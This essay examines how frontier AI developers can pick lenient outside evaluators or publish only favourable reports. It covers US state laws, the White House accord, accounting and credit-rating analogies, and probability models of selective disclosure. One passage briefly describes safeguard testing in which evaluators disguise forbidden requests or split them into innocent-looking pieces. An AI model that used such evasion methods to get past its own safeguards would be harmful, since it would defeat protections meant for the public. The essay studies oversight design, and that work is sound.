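# Evaluator shopping and checkbox compliance in third-party AI evaluation

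## Who evaluates AI models from outside, and who chooses them

In a third-party AI evaluation, an outside organisation examines an AI model or the company that built it. These evaluations matter most for frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose models, because almost nobody outside these companies can see how they test and guard their models. Outside evaluation used to be a courtesy that some developers extended to a few research groups. During 2026 it also became the subject of state law, a bill in Congress and promises to the White House.

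In most of these arrangements the developer hires its own evaluator. This allows evaluator shopping, in which a developer picks an evaluator, or an evaluation to rely on, because it expects a favourable result. It also allows checkbox compliance, in which a developer meets the formal terms of an evaluation that gives little information about whether the model is safe.

### What an evaluator examines

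Suppose a developer's published policy requires any model that can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon to ship with stronger protections. An evaluator could approach that policy in several ways.

A capability test measures what the model can do. The evaluator sets problems that a weapon-maker would have to solve, or harmless stand-ins for them, and compares the answers with those of trained biologists. Ideally the developer supplies a version of the model that does not refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a June 2026 essay from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside verification, relays OpenAI's guidance that results depend on the tools, memory and budget the evaluator gives the model. A reader who sees only a low score therefore cannot tell whether the model or the test was weak.

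A safeguard test examines the product as customers get it. The evaluator plays the attacker, disguising a forbidden request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, and records how much skill and time it takes to get through. A model can do badly on the capability test because it has too much dangerous knowledge, but do well on the safeguard test because nobody can extract that knowledge. Developers want roughly this result when they release a powerful model.

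In a review of safety claims, the evaluator examines the company itself, reading internal test records and interviewing staff to judge whether the evidence supports what the developer has told the public, for instance that a new model falls below the danger threshold. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that this work should extend well beyond public products to cover models a company uses only in-house, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

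Brundage and colleagues also grade evaluations by how much the evaluator must trust the developer, on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the evaluator relies on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, the evaluator could rule out any significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the upper two not yet feasible. Many of them work for evaluators, who would gain from deeper access, but their low rating of current practice also reflects poorly on their own field.

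Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that an evaluator's finding should apply only to the version, use and conditions examined, so an updated model needs a new evaluation. The developer controls the release schedule, and therefore how soon findings go out of date.

### The people who rely on the findings

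Other people besides the developer and the evaluator act on an evaluation's results. Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers. Kalkar and colleagues add hospitals, banks, employers and other organisations that use models built by others, and the people those organisations serve.

Outside readers of an evaluation, such as insurers, have the most at stake in its honesty and the least influence over it, because they are not party to the contract. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers give an evaluator non-public information, they usually do so under one-off agreements whose terms outsiders rarely see. An insurer reading a summary of a favourable evaluation may have no way of knowing how many days the evaluator had, which tests the developer ruled out, or whether the evaluator was free to publish unfavourable results.

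### Internal, commissioned, invited and government testing

Developers test their own models before release, and their staff have better access than any other evaluators. They know the system, hold the records and can work on it for months, but they also work for the company that wants to release it.

In a commissioned evaluation, the developer hires and pays an outside organisation. The contract sets out what the evaluator will examine, the deadline, and what it may publish.

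In an invited evaluation, the developer gives an outside group early or special access but pays no fee, and the group covers its own costs from grants or donations. The developer can still decline to invite the group again. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the company sets the terms in both commissioned and invited evaluations. Commissioning can create a conflict of interest, while invitations give the developer no ongoing reason to seek scrutiny and can still come with limits on reporting. They also cite reports of developers withholding details of the model and giving evaluators very little time.

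In government testing, a public agency evaluates the model. In the United States the main body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department; Britain has its AI Security Institute. An agency does not need the developer's money, and the developer cannot replace it with a friendlier one. In the United States, though, developers can decline to take part. The White House drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models to support an executive order of 2 June 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials discussed the framework with the large AI companies in early August but did not publish the text. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged President Trump on 9 September to release it. Outsiders cannot check what the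 government looks for until he does.

Researchers can also buy ordinary access to a public product and test it uninvited, and the developer has no say in who does this. Brundage and colleagues think that most third-party assessments rely on public products and public information. But testers with only this access cannot see internal records or unreleased models, so they cannot settle the questions about company conduct that a review of safety claims is meant to answer.

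### The IVO model

Much of the American legislation builds on the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. As Fathom describes the model, government decides which outcomes count as safe, licensed organisations separate from both government and developers compete to verify whether systems achieve them, and companies that pass gain a mark of trust and some legal clarity.

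*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, traces the idea of private AI oversight to two writers. Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which companies must buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the state. Dean Ball argued for a version he calls "private governance", which Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than the people who build them and that fixed rules become outdated, whereas private verifiers work close to the technology and competition keeps them effective.

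Licensing determines who may evaluate AI models, but in a competitive market developers choose their own evaluators. LawAI regards this as the approach's key design flaw and would prefer compulsory liability insurance. Fathom, which supports verification, criticises an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors. It would prefer evaluators with a government licence and protections for their financial independence. It also concedes that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better than mandatory verification, which it favours for catastrophic risks.

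### Who must be evaluated, who picks and who pays

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", all of which the company designs itself (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

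The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. The National Law Review points out that it also sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, imposes no duty to publish, and gives the government no role in selecting or approving the auditor. CNA (2026) reported that the White House added deadlines on 3 December, with the companies agreeing to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls a month later, by 31 January 2027.

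On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its terms. The law covers "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each must retain an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explaining each deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney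 General. A developer that fails to have the audit done risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

Under the enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an auditor assesses a developer partly against the developer's own work. The Act requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It lists the topics the framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, but the developer sets those thresholds, so an auditor can find full compliance with a lax framework.

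The Act is stricter about money. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's account of the bill before signature, describes a ban on any financial interest between developer and auditor apart from the fee, and on any fee that depends on the result. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that the enacted version bars financial interests. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular finding, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year.

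Connecticut's pilot, created by a May 2026 law that Kalkar and colleagues list as HB 5222, lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against state standards. Participation is voluntary. Companies have an incentive to join because a certificate can count as supporting evidence in a civil case, though it does not shield them entirely. The company seeking a certificate would typically choose which approved IVO to use and pay for the assessment.

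**California SB 813.** Accounts of SB 813 conflict because the bill changed so much in the legislature. An early draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the Attorney General designate private certifiers and given developers of certified models a legal presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over harm. LawAI describes a bill with a liability shield and reports that it failed this session. The shield did fail, but a slimmer, voluntary version of the bill passed. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, announced that the Governor had signed it on 9 September 2026.

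The final text, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs. It explicitly does not require anyone to engage an IVO to develop or operate an AI system in the state. An IVO may accept payment from the party it assesses "at reasonable market rates", so long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the results. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but these reports don't have to include its findings.

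AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of an AI system's compliance with state law must first register with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not review their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. Legislators narrowed an earlier version that would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards. Under the Act, reasonable pay from the client is not in itself a conflict of interest, and the audit report goes to the client.

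Members of both parties introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026, and Congress had not passed it by early December. The July version would require independent verification organizations (IVOs) licensed by the Commerce Department to assess the largest developers every six months. LawAI interprets the bill to mean that developers would hire the IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. On that reading, the government would decide which IVOs are eligible, and each developer would choose among them.

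The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test those models. They can go without if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if an early search finds no suitable evaluator. The signatory runs that search and appoints the evaluator.

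| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | Who must be evaluated | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed; voluntary | Signatory companies, by their own promise | The company | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, yearly | The developer | The developer; fee may not depend on results |
| Connecticut pilot | Law; voluntary | Nobody | The company, from up to five approved IVOs | Typically the company |
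| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | Nobody | The company, if it wants an IVO | The company may; fee may not depend on results |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration from 2029 | Nobody; it regulates auditors | The client, from registered auditors | The client may |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Largest frontier developers, twice a year | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Typically the developer |
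| EU Code of Practice | In force; voluntary | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The signatory | Left to the signatory |

As of December 2026, a frontier developer usually chooses its own evaluator. All of these instruments leave that choice to the party under evaluation, though the stricter ones shorten the list from which it may choose. Developers have even more control where no law applies. Kalkar and colleagues find that they largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. Kalkar and colleagues run evaluation organisations, so they have a stake in this complaint, but Brundage and colleagues, who want a large private auditing industry, and LawAI, which distrusts the idea, describe much the same situation.

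## What evaluator shopping is and the forms it takes

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals aimed mainly at the US federal government, Anthropic (2026) warns that companies may engage in "evaluator shopping", seeking out whichever evaluators "will ask the least of them and be most generous in their assessments". Anthropic is itself one of the companies that compulsory evaluation would cover. To reduce the risk, it suggests having government agencies rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as how rigorously they reason in public, and assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The three-sentence passage leaves the details of both remedies open.

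A developer hoping for a good report might be drawn to an evaluator that asks for little or to one that judges generously. The first might apply strict standards but request few records and finish in a week. The second might read everything but give the company the benefit of every doubt.

A developer is evaluator shopping when it chooses an evaluator, or chooses which evaluation to rely on, because it expects favourable findings. This can happen without the evaluator doing anything wrong or the developer replacing anyone. One test is whether the developer would have made the same choice if it had expected a harsher report. If so, it wasn't shopping, even if the report turned out to be favourable.

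### Opinion shopping and ratings shopping

The idea comes from accounting. In 1985 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked for public comment on "opinion shopping". *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping* (Rietberg, 1988) quotes the SEC's definition, in which a company changes accountants to find one who will interpret accounting principles in a way that hides the economic substance of a transaction.

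Rietberg illustrates this with an imaginary manufacturer that needs to spend heavily on a new technology for several years and doesn't want the spending to make its accounts look worse. It sets up a subsidiary, sells the subsidiary's stock to outside investors and lends it the research money, while keeping a dominant position on the subsidiary's board. The manufacturer's auditors insist on combining the two companies' accounts. A second accounting firm says it would approve separate ones, so the manufacturer fires the first firm and hires the second.

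Real companies did much the same. In the speech *Enforcement and the In-House Professional*, SEC lawyer Powers (1985) described Broadview Financial, a savings and loan holding company. Broadview had counted a $4 million fee from a land sale as revenue, although the money came from a loan Broadview itself had made to finance the purchase. When its auditors learned this and called for a correction, Broadview approached four other large accounting firms and eventually found one that would endorse the original treatment.

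Ratings shopping is the credit-rating equivalent of evaluator shopping. A company that issues a bond can ask several agencies to rate the bond and usually decides which ratings to publish, so it can hide an unwelcome rating without dismissing the agency that gave it.

Writers on AI had borrowed the idea before Anthropic did. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) used "opinion shopping" to describe companies looking for AI auditors with favourable views or less strict methods. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warned that developers might select especially friendly auditors, and proposed giving early access to a group of auditors the developer had not chosen.

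### Five forms

The simplest form is to pick the evaluator that seems likely to be lenient. Suppose two firms bid to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. One has a record of publicly disputing its clients' conclusions and the other has never done so. A developer that hires the second firm for that reason is shopping, as is one that renews a contract because last year's evaluator was easy to please. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) makes this point about financial audits, where a company can shop by keeping its auditor as well as by switching. Outsiders will rarely notice, because they see one evaluator and one favourable report. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published model documentation sometimes omits even the evaluator's name.

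In selective disclosure, a developer obtains several evaluations and publishes only the most favorable. This can work even if every evaluator is strict and every published sentence is true, as long as contracts stop the evaluators with less favorable results from publishing on their own.

A developer can also restrict the scope, access or time so that any evaluator would find little. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers might then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the example holds regardless. Brundage and colleagues explain that narrowing the scope is easy at an AI company because a frontier developer runs many systems at once, including internal research models,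 preview builds for partners and customer versions with different guardrails. An evaluator who examines only the best-behaved system can report accurately and still mislead anyone who takes the result as a verdict on the company. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators often end up examining whatever is easiest without anyone intending it, so a narrow scope alone doesn't prove that the developer was shopping.

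Refusing access helps a company only if evaluators respond leniently. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, describes the dilemma this creates for evaluators. If an evaluator fills a gap in the evidence with a best guess, a company that is doing worse than people suppose gains by withholding the evidence. If the evaluator assumes the worst, the score may be wrong, and the company can tell its staff that the evaluator has no idea what is going on. Something like this happened to AI Lab Watch, which scored developers on safety. It rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind thought the project less credible as a result.

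Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do, and that disputes go to arbitration. Anthropic proposes letting a government agency treat an evaluation with too little time or access as a violation, which could lead to fines or a ban on releasing further models. Its proposal treats this as separate from "evaluator shopping", a term it uses only for the choice of evaluator.

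One form of evaluator shopping is dropping an evaluator after bad findings, which is the form the SEC had in mind in 1985. The developer already has an adverse finding, and someone outside the company knows about it. The replacement evaluator can take the finding into account only if it learns of it. Powers described two savings and loan associations that dismissed their auditors after a dispute about how to account for certain securities. The new accountants never asked why their predecessors had disagreed, and the SEC disciplined them. A new AI evaluator might ask and get no answer because the earlier one had signed a confidentiality agreement. If a developer works with evaluators by invitation, it can drop one without a dismissal by not inviting it again.

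Finally, a developer can choose the standard or the jurisdiction. For instance, it could seek a voluntary certificate only in Connecticut or California, whichever has the easier criteria. The same honest evaluator might pass a model under one state's criteria and fail it under the other's. Desai warns that because the White House accord sets no standards for evaluators, two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. A developer that sets its own standard, as Illinois allows, can achieve a similar effect, but this is closer to checkbox compliance because the developer weakens the test itself.

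### Catering is the evaluator's doing

Developers shop for evaluators, while evaluators cater to developers by softening their standards to win or keep clients. Rietberg describes a client that threatens to take its business elsewhere until the auditor gives in, and an auditor who feels pressure without being threatened, knowing that other firms would sign. Neither client changes auditors, so a count of auditor changes would miss both cases.

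Laws that forbid fees tied to the result deal with only part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator may still believe that future work or continued access to the developer's models depends on favourable findings.

The two practices reinforce each other. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes that where clients can shop, an auditing firm that insists on strict independence takes a business risk. But either practice can occur alone. A developer might choose an evaluator for its expertise and get a lenient report because the evaluator wants next year's contract. Another might commission five honest evaluators and publish only the report it likes. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, writing about credit ratings for CEPR, a network of economists, conclude that shopping by issuers and conflicts of interest at the agencies can each bias ratings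 on their own, and that fixing only one is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Choosing on competence, security or price

Most reasons for preferring one evaluator to another are legitimate. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists supplementing the company's own expertise as one purpose of outside assessment. A developer with that purpose has to choose an evaluator for its skill. Security matters too, since an evaluator may receive a version of the model without its usual protections. Anthropic wants evaluators with such access to maintain security in proportion to the harm a leak could do.

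Rietberg separates "auditor shopping", which may be a legitimate search for better or cheaper accountants, from opinion shopping, and warns that a company can use the first to hide the second. Statistics from the 1980s show how hard the two are to tell apart from outside. According to Powers, 523 public American companies changed auditors in 1984, 75% more than in 1981. He attributed the great majority of the changes to competition among accounting firms, but he also described a widespread feeling at the SEC that opinion shopping was too often the reason. Neither Powers nor Rietberg could say how often it was, because a company can easily give an innocent reason for a change.

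Price is the least clear-cut of the three. If two equally thorough evaluators bid for the same work, taking the cheaper bid is ordinary business. But an evaluation is often cheap because it is short. A developer that picks a ten-day evaluation over a forty-day one may want to save money, to give the evaluator less time to find problems, or both.

### Hard cases

If only one organisation has the biosecurity skills that a test requires, hiring it isn't shopping, because the developer would have had to hire the same organisation even if it had expected a harsh report. If the organisation turns out to be lenient, the report may be worthless, but the fault lies in its standards or in catering. The developer could still shop in other ways, such as by giving the specialists too few days. It could also create the shortage by writing the qualifications so that only a friendly organisation meets them.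 Restrictive qualifications could also help a developer avoid external evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice, which allows a developer to go without an evaluator if an early search finds no suitable one.

Whether a developer is shopping when it replaces an evaluator that leaked depends on what the evaluator revealed. Anthropic's proposal would forbid evaluators to disclose confidential material, such as a model's architecture or cost, but would generally leave them free to publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. By that standard, a developer may fairly dismiss an evaluator that disclosed the architecture, but it is shopping if it calls an unwelcome published criticism a "leak" and then changes evaluators. In some cases an evaluator will do both, for example by reporting a serious flaw in March and mishandling a confidential file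 in April. Outsiders could then judge the developer's motive by what it did next. Hiring an equally demanding replacement and giving it the March findings would suggest that the leak was the real reason.

A developer may retrain a model after one evaluator finds that it gives dangerous help, and a second evaluator may then pass the new version. The two reports concern different models, so publishing the second isn't necessarily misleading, but it is if the developer changed only the model's answers to the questions the first evaluator asked.

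The hardest case may be a developer that sincerely thinks its evaluator is wrong. Almost any company with a bad report can find fault with the methods, and sometimes it will be right. The developer then wants both better science and a better result, and outsiders can't separate the two motives. If it publishes both evaluators' reports along with its objections, readers can judge the disagreement, and the motive matters much less.

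### Why shopping misleads even when every evaluator is honest

Suppose a model is unsafe, and each evaluator has a 20% chance of passing it because the tests are imperfect. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the chance that all *n* of them catch the problem is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. This is 49% for three evaluators and 67% for five. A developer that commissions five evaluations and publishes only a pass will therefore have a favourable report on an unsafe model about two times out of three, even if no evaluator is lenient or corrupt.

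How much this misleads a reader depends on what else the reader knows. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, and a safe model passes each evaluation 90% of the time while an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. The published report could be identical in three situations. If the model was evaluated once and passed, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 10% to 2.4%. If the published pass is the best of five results, the chance is about 7%. If the reader also learned that the other four evaluators had failed the model, the chance would be 99%.

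Shopping on this scale is affordable for any company above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an evaluation at their most basic level of assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000, so five would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. Time is a tighter limit, since each evaluation takes several weeks to a few months, but a developer could run them in parallel.

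Skreta and Veldkamp formalised the same effect in 2009 to explain the inflated credit ratings that preceded the financial crisis. In their model, each agency's forecast of an asset's value is right on average, and the issuer decides which forecasts to publish. The highest of several honest forecasts overstates the asset's value, and it does so by more when the forecasts differ more. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of three independent forecasts exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of five by 1.16.

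Whether an issuer shops for ratings depends on how complex the asset is. For a simple asset the agencies nearly agree, so the issuer publishes every rating, because more information reassures investors and raises the price. Past a certain level of complexity, the ratings differ enough to make hiding some of them worthwhile. An issuer might even prefer to create more complicated assets, to get a wider spread of ratings to choose from. This could explain why issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s without much rating inflation until the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp cite as evidence that complex bundles of debt defaulted far more often than simple corporate bonds with identical ratings. Conflicts of interest or honest mistakes at the agencies could also have produced that pattern, and Skreta and Veldkamp accept that both probably played a part alongside shopping.

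Frontier AI evaluation looks more like the complex asset. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators' methods and effort vary substantially, and that the results of simulated attacks depend on the attacker's skill. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), which draws on case studies of auditing, is consistent with the model in accepting auditors chosen by the audited company only where the risks are well understood and the testing is standardised.

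Skreta and Veldkamp add that shopping raises prices only while buyers are unaware of it, because investors who know about it discount published ratings. An AI company's customers would find it harder to discount reports accurately, since they rarely know how many evaluations the company commissioned. If they discounted every favourable report equally, they would also penalise a developer that commissioned only one evaluation and published it.

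### When evaluators make the same mistakes

The 49% and 67% figures assume that evaluators err independently, but they may not, because evaluators who rely on the same public benchmarks will share those benchmarks' blind spots. Skreta and Veldkamp make a similar point about credit ratings. Complexity alone would make some ratings too high and others too low, so honest error can explain the inflation only if many agencies made the same mistake, such as underestimating how likely mortgages were to default together.

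Suppose instead that the evaluators' shared methods lead them all to the same verdict with probability *r*, and that they otherwise judge independently. Each evaluator still passes the unsafe model 20% of the time, and *r* is the correlation between any two verdicts. The chance that at least one of *n* evaluators passes it becomes 0.2*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − 0.8ⁿ).

| Evaluations commissioned | At least one pass, independent errors (*r* = 0) | Half correlated (*r* = 0.5) | Identical errors (*r* = 1) |
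|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% | 20% |

A developer gains less from publishing the best of several evaluations when the evaluators' errors are correlated, and nothing when the errors are identical. Correlation also makes agreement among evaluators less reassuring. Three evaluators will all pass the unsafe model only 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, about 10% of the time at a correlation of one half, and 20% of the time if their errors are identical. A rule requiring three favourable reports would stop most shopping if errors were independent, but far less if they were correlated.

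A developer that controls scope and access can deliberately cause shared errors by showing every evaluator the same well-behaved system, which also makes each evaluator more likely to miss the problem. If this raised each one's chance of passing the unsafe model from 20% to 90%, a single evaluation would be more likely to produce a pass than five were before. The developer could then publish every report it commissioned.

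## Why letting developers choose can bend the findings

Selective disclosure can mislead readers even when every evaluator is honest. Letting developers choose their evaluators also gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. This argument rests on four claims: evaluators want to be hired again, developers can predict which evaluators will be lenient, readers of a favourable report cannot tell whether the model was safe or the evaluator was lenient, and leniency is exposed too rarely or too late for the risk to deter it. If all four are true, lenient evaluators will gradually take work from strict ones. Each claim faces a serious objection, and the argument holds better for some kinds of evaluation than for others.

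### When leniency pays

Suppose an evaluator has found something its client won't like and is deciding whether to soften the report. If it cares only about money, softening pays when

*qV* > *pR*

Here *q* is how much a softened report raises the chance of keeping the client, *V* is the value of the client's future business, *p* is the chance that someone exposes the leniency, and *R* is what the evaluator would lose if that happened.

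In a hypothetical case, a softened report raises the chance of renewal from 40% to 90%, so *q* is 0.5. The client is worth $20 million, the chance of exposure is 5%, and exposure would cost the evaluator $100 million. On average, leniency then brings in $10 million and costs $5 million, so the evaluator profits from it. If the chance of exposure were above 10%, the evaluator would lose money on average.

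Most evaluators care about more than money, so the condition measures the strength of the temptation and does not predict who will give in. Bans on fees that depend on the result, like those in Illinois and California, do not affect *V*, because *V* comes from future contracts.

### Evaluators want repeat business

*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review) points out that companies hire, pay and sometimes fire their financial auditors, who ostensibly represent other people. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites research showing that a company becomes more likely to change auditors after a critical report. AI evaluators that charge nothing are in a similar position. A nonprofit that exists to study frontier models needs the developer to invite it back, and losing access could hurt it as much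 as losing revenue would hurt a firm.

But an important client can also make an evaluator more careful. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested whether the largest American accounting firms went easy on the clients they depended on most. These firms work through local offices, so the study measured each client's size relative to the other clients of its office. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive the coming year if it was a large client. They also allowed large clients less freedom in their accounting estimates. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the risk of lawsuits and lost reputation, which is greatest when a bad audit involves a prominent company. A suit over a 10% fall in the value of General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the big accounting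 firms.

The finding is evidence against a simple link between dependence and leniency. But the study assumed that auditors were objective with their small clients, so it could not have detected leniency towards all clients. The auditors also had reason to fear lawsuits from shareholders. Someone harmed by an AI model that an evaluator had passed would probably find it harder to sue, because they hadn't bought anything based on the evaluator's report.

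### Why a long client list protects independence

The best-known theoretical defence of auditors paid by their clients comes from DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality* and a companion paper of the same year. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out the argument. An auditor bids below cost for the first year, learns the client's business, and then earns more than its costs in later years. The client has leverage because it can threaten to take those later profits away. But an auditor that gives in and is found out stands to lose similar profits from all its other clients. Those profits act as a "collateral bond" against cheating, and the bond is larger for a firm with more clients.

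In the terms used above, *R* grows with the number of clients. If an evaluator has *n* clients of equal value and exposure would cost it all the others, *R* is (*n* − 1)*V*, and leniency pays only while *p* is below *q*/(*n* − 1). With the same invented figures for *q* and *V*:

| Clients worth $20 million each | Loss if exposed | Leniency pays while the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
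| 2 | $20 million | 50% |
| 3 | $40 million | 25% |
| 6 | $100 million | 10% |
| 26 | $500 million | 2% |
| 101 | $2 billion | 0.5% |

Frontier AI is near the top of this table. Six companies signed the White House accord, and the Illinois audit duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An evaluator whose only clients were the six signatories, each paying the same amount, would get about 17% of its income from each. Reynolds and Francis found that the average client made up about 8% of the business of its auditor's local office, measured by the sales of the companies audited. They also cite Australian guidance with a suggested ceiling of 15% of an office's fees.

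A small market weakens the bond in other ways. DeAngelo's argument depends on the other clients leaving a disgraced auditor, which they will do if their own investors stop trusting its name. But developers that also prefer lenient evaluators may stay. If only half of the other clients left, the six-client evaluator's threshold would double from 10% to 20%. A strict evaluator also risks losing more business in a small market, because every potential customer will hear about a harsh report. If one such report cut the chance of keeping two other clients by a quarter each, the gain from leniency would double to $20 million. Together, the two effects would raise the threshold to 40%.

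An evaluator can also work for banks, hospitals or governments, and one that earned only a few percent of its income from frontier developers would have much less to fear from any one of them. This protects the firm more than the people inside it. Moore and colleagues observe that an individual audit partner's career can depend heavily on a single account even when the firm's survival does not. Large firms also have more services to sell. By 1999, the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, though researchers disagree about whether consulting fees biased their audits.

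Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown the learning effect in DeAngelo's theory to be significant, and that the theory was very vague about how a big bond is connected to the chance of finding a problem. Moore and colleagues judged the research inconclusive on whether large audit firms resist pressure better than smaller ones.

Governments seem reluctant to leave concentrated, dangerous industries to private auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies were more involved where markets were concentrated and where the stakes for outsiders were high. The comparison does not establish that public involvement works better.

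### Developers can predict who will be lenient

There is good reason to doubt that developers can pick out lenient evaluators with any precision. An evaluator can hardly advertise that it is lenient, since a reputation for leniency would make its reports worthless, and a developer cannot know how a test will come out before it is run.

Developers have useful information when they choose an evaluator. A developer tests its own models, so it can see what last year's evaluator missed. Before signing a contract, it discusses scope, access and timing with each candidate and learns how hard each one pushes. A low bid may also suggest that an evaluator will be accommodating. Moore and colleagues describe "low-balling", in which auditors offer a discount to start a relationship that could become profitable later. They cite some evidence that this makes auditors more willing to accept what the client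 wants, though other studies disagree. *Both eyes open* (2023), which uses game theory to model a market of private AI regulators, raises the possibility that staff will leave AI companies to found such regulators, in which case developers would be choosing among former colleagues.

A developer may not need to predict which evaluators are lenient, because leaving the ones it finds unreasonable can be enough to end up with a lenient one. Suppose that half the evaluators in a large pool are lenient and pass an unsafe model 80% of the time, while the other half are strict and pass it 20% of the time. A developer with unsafe models picks an evaluator at random, and each year it keeps that evaluator after a pass or picks again at random after a failure. The chance that its evaluator is lenient rises from 50% in the first year to 65% in the second and about 73% in the third, and eventually settles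 at 80%.

### Readers cannot tell leniency from safety

Developers with safe models have a reason to want strict evaluators, because a pass from a strict evaluator is worth more. Simunic and Stein describe the same logic in accounting. When investors suspect that managers may be hiding something, honest managers gain by hiring a credible auditor, and a company going public will often replace its local accountants with a nationally known firm. This works only if outsiders can rank the auditors. They don't see the details of the examination, so they judge auditors by name, and frontier AI evaluation is too young to have many names that an insurer or a hospital would recognise.

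Supporters of private certification also cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark consumers trust although manufacturers pay for the testing. Law professor Gabriel Weil replies in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might harm, so they insist on honest tests. But much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never chose the product. A company hit by a cyberattack from someone else's AI model had no say over who evaluated that model.

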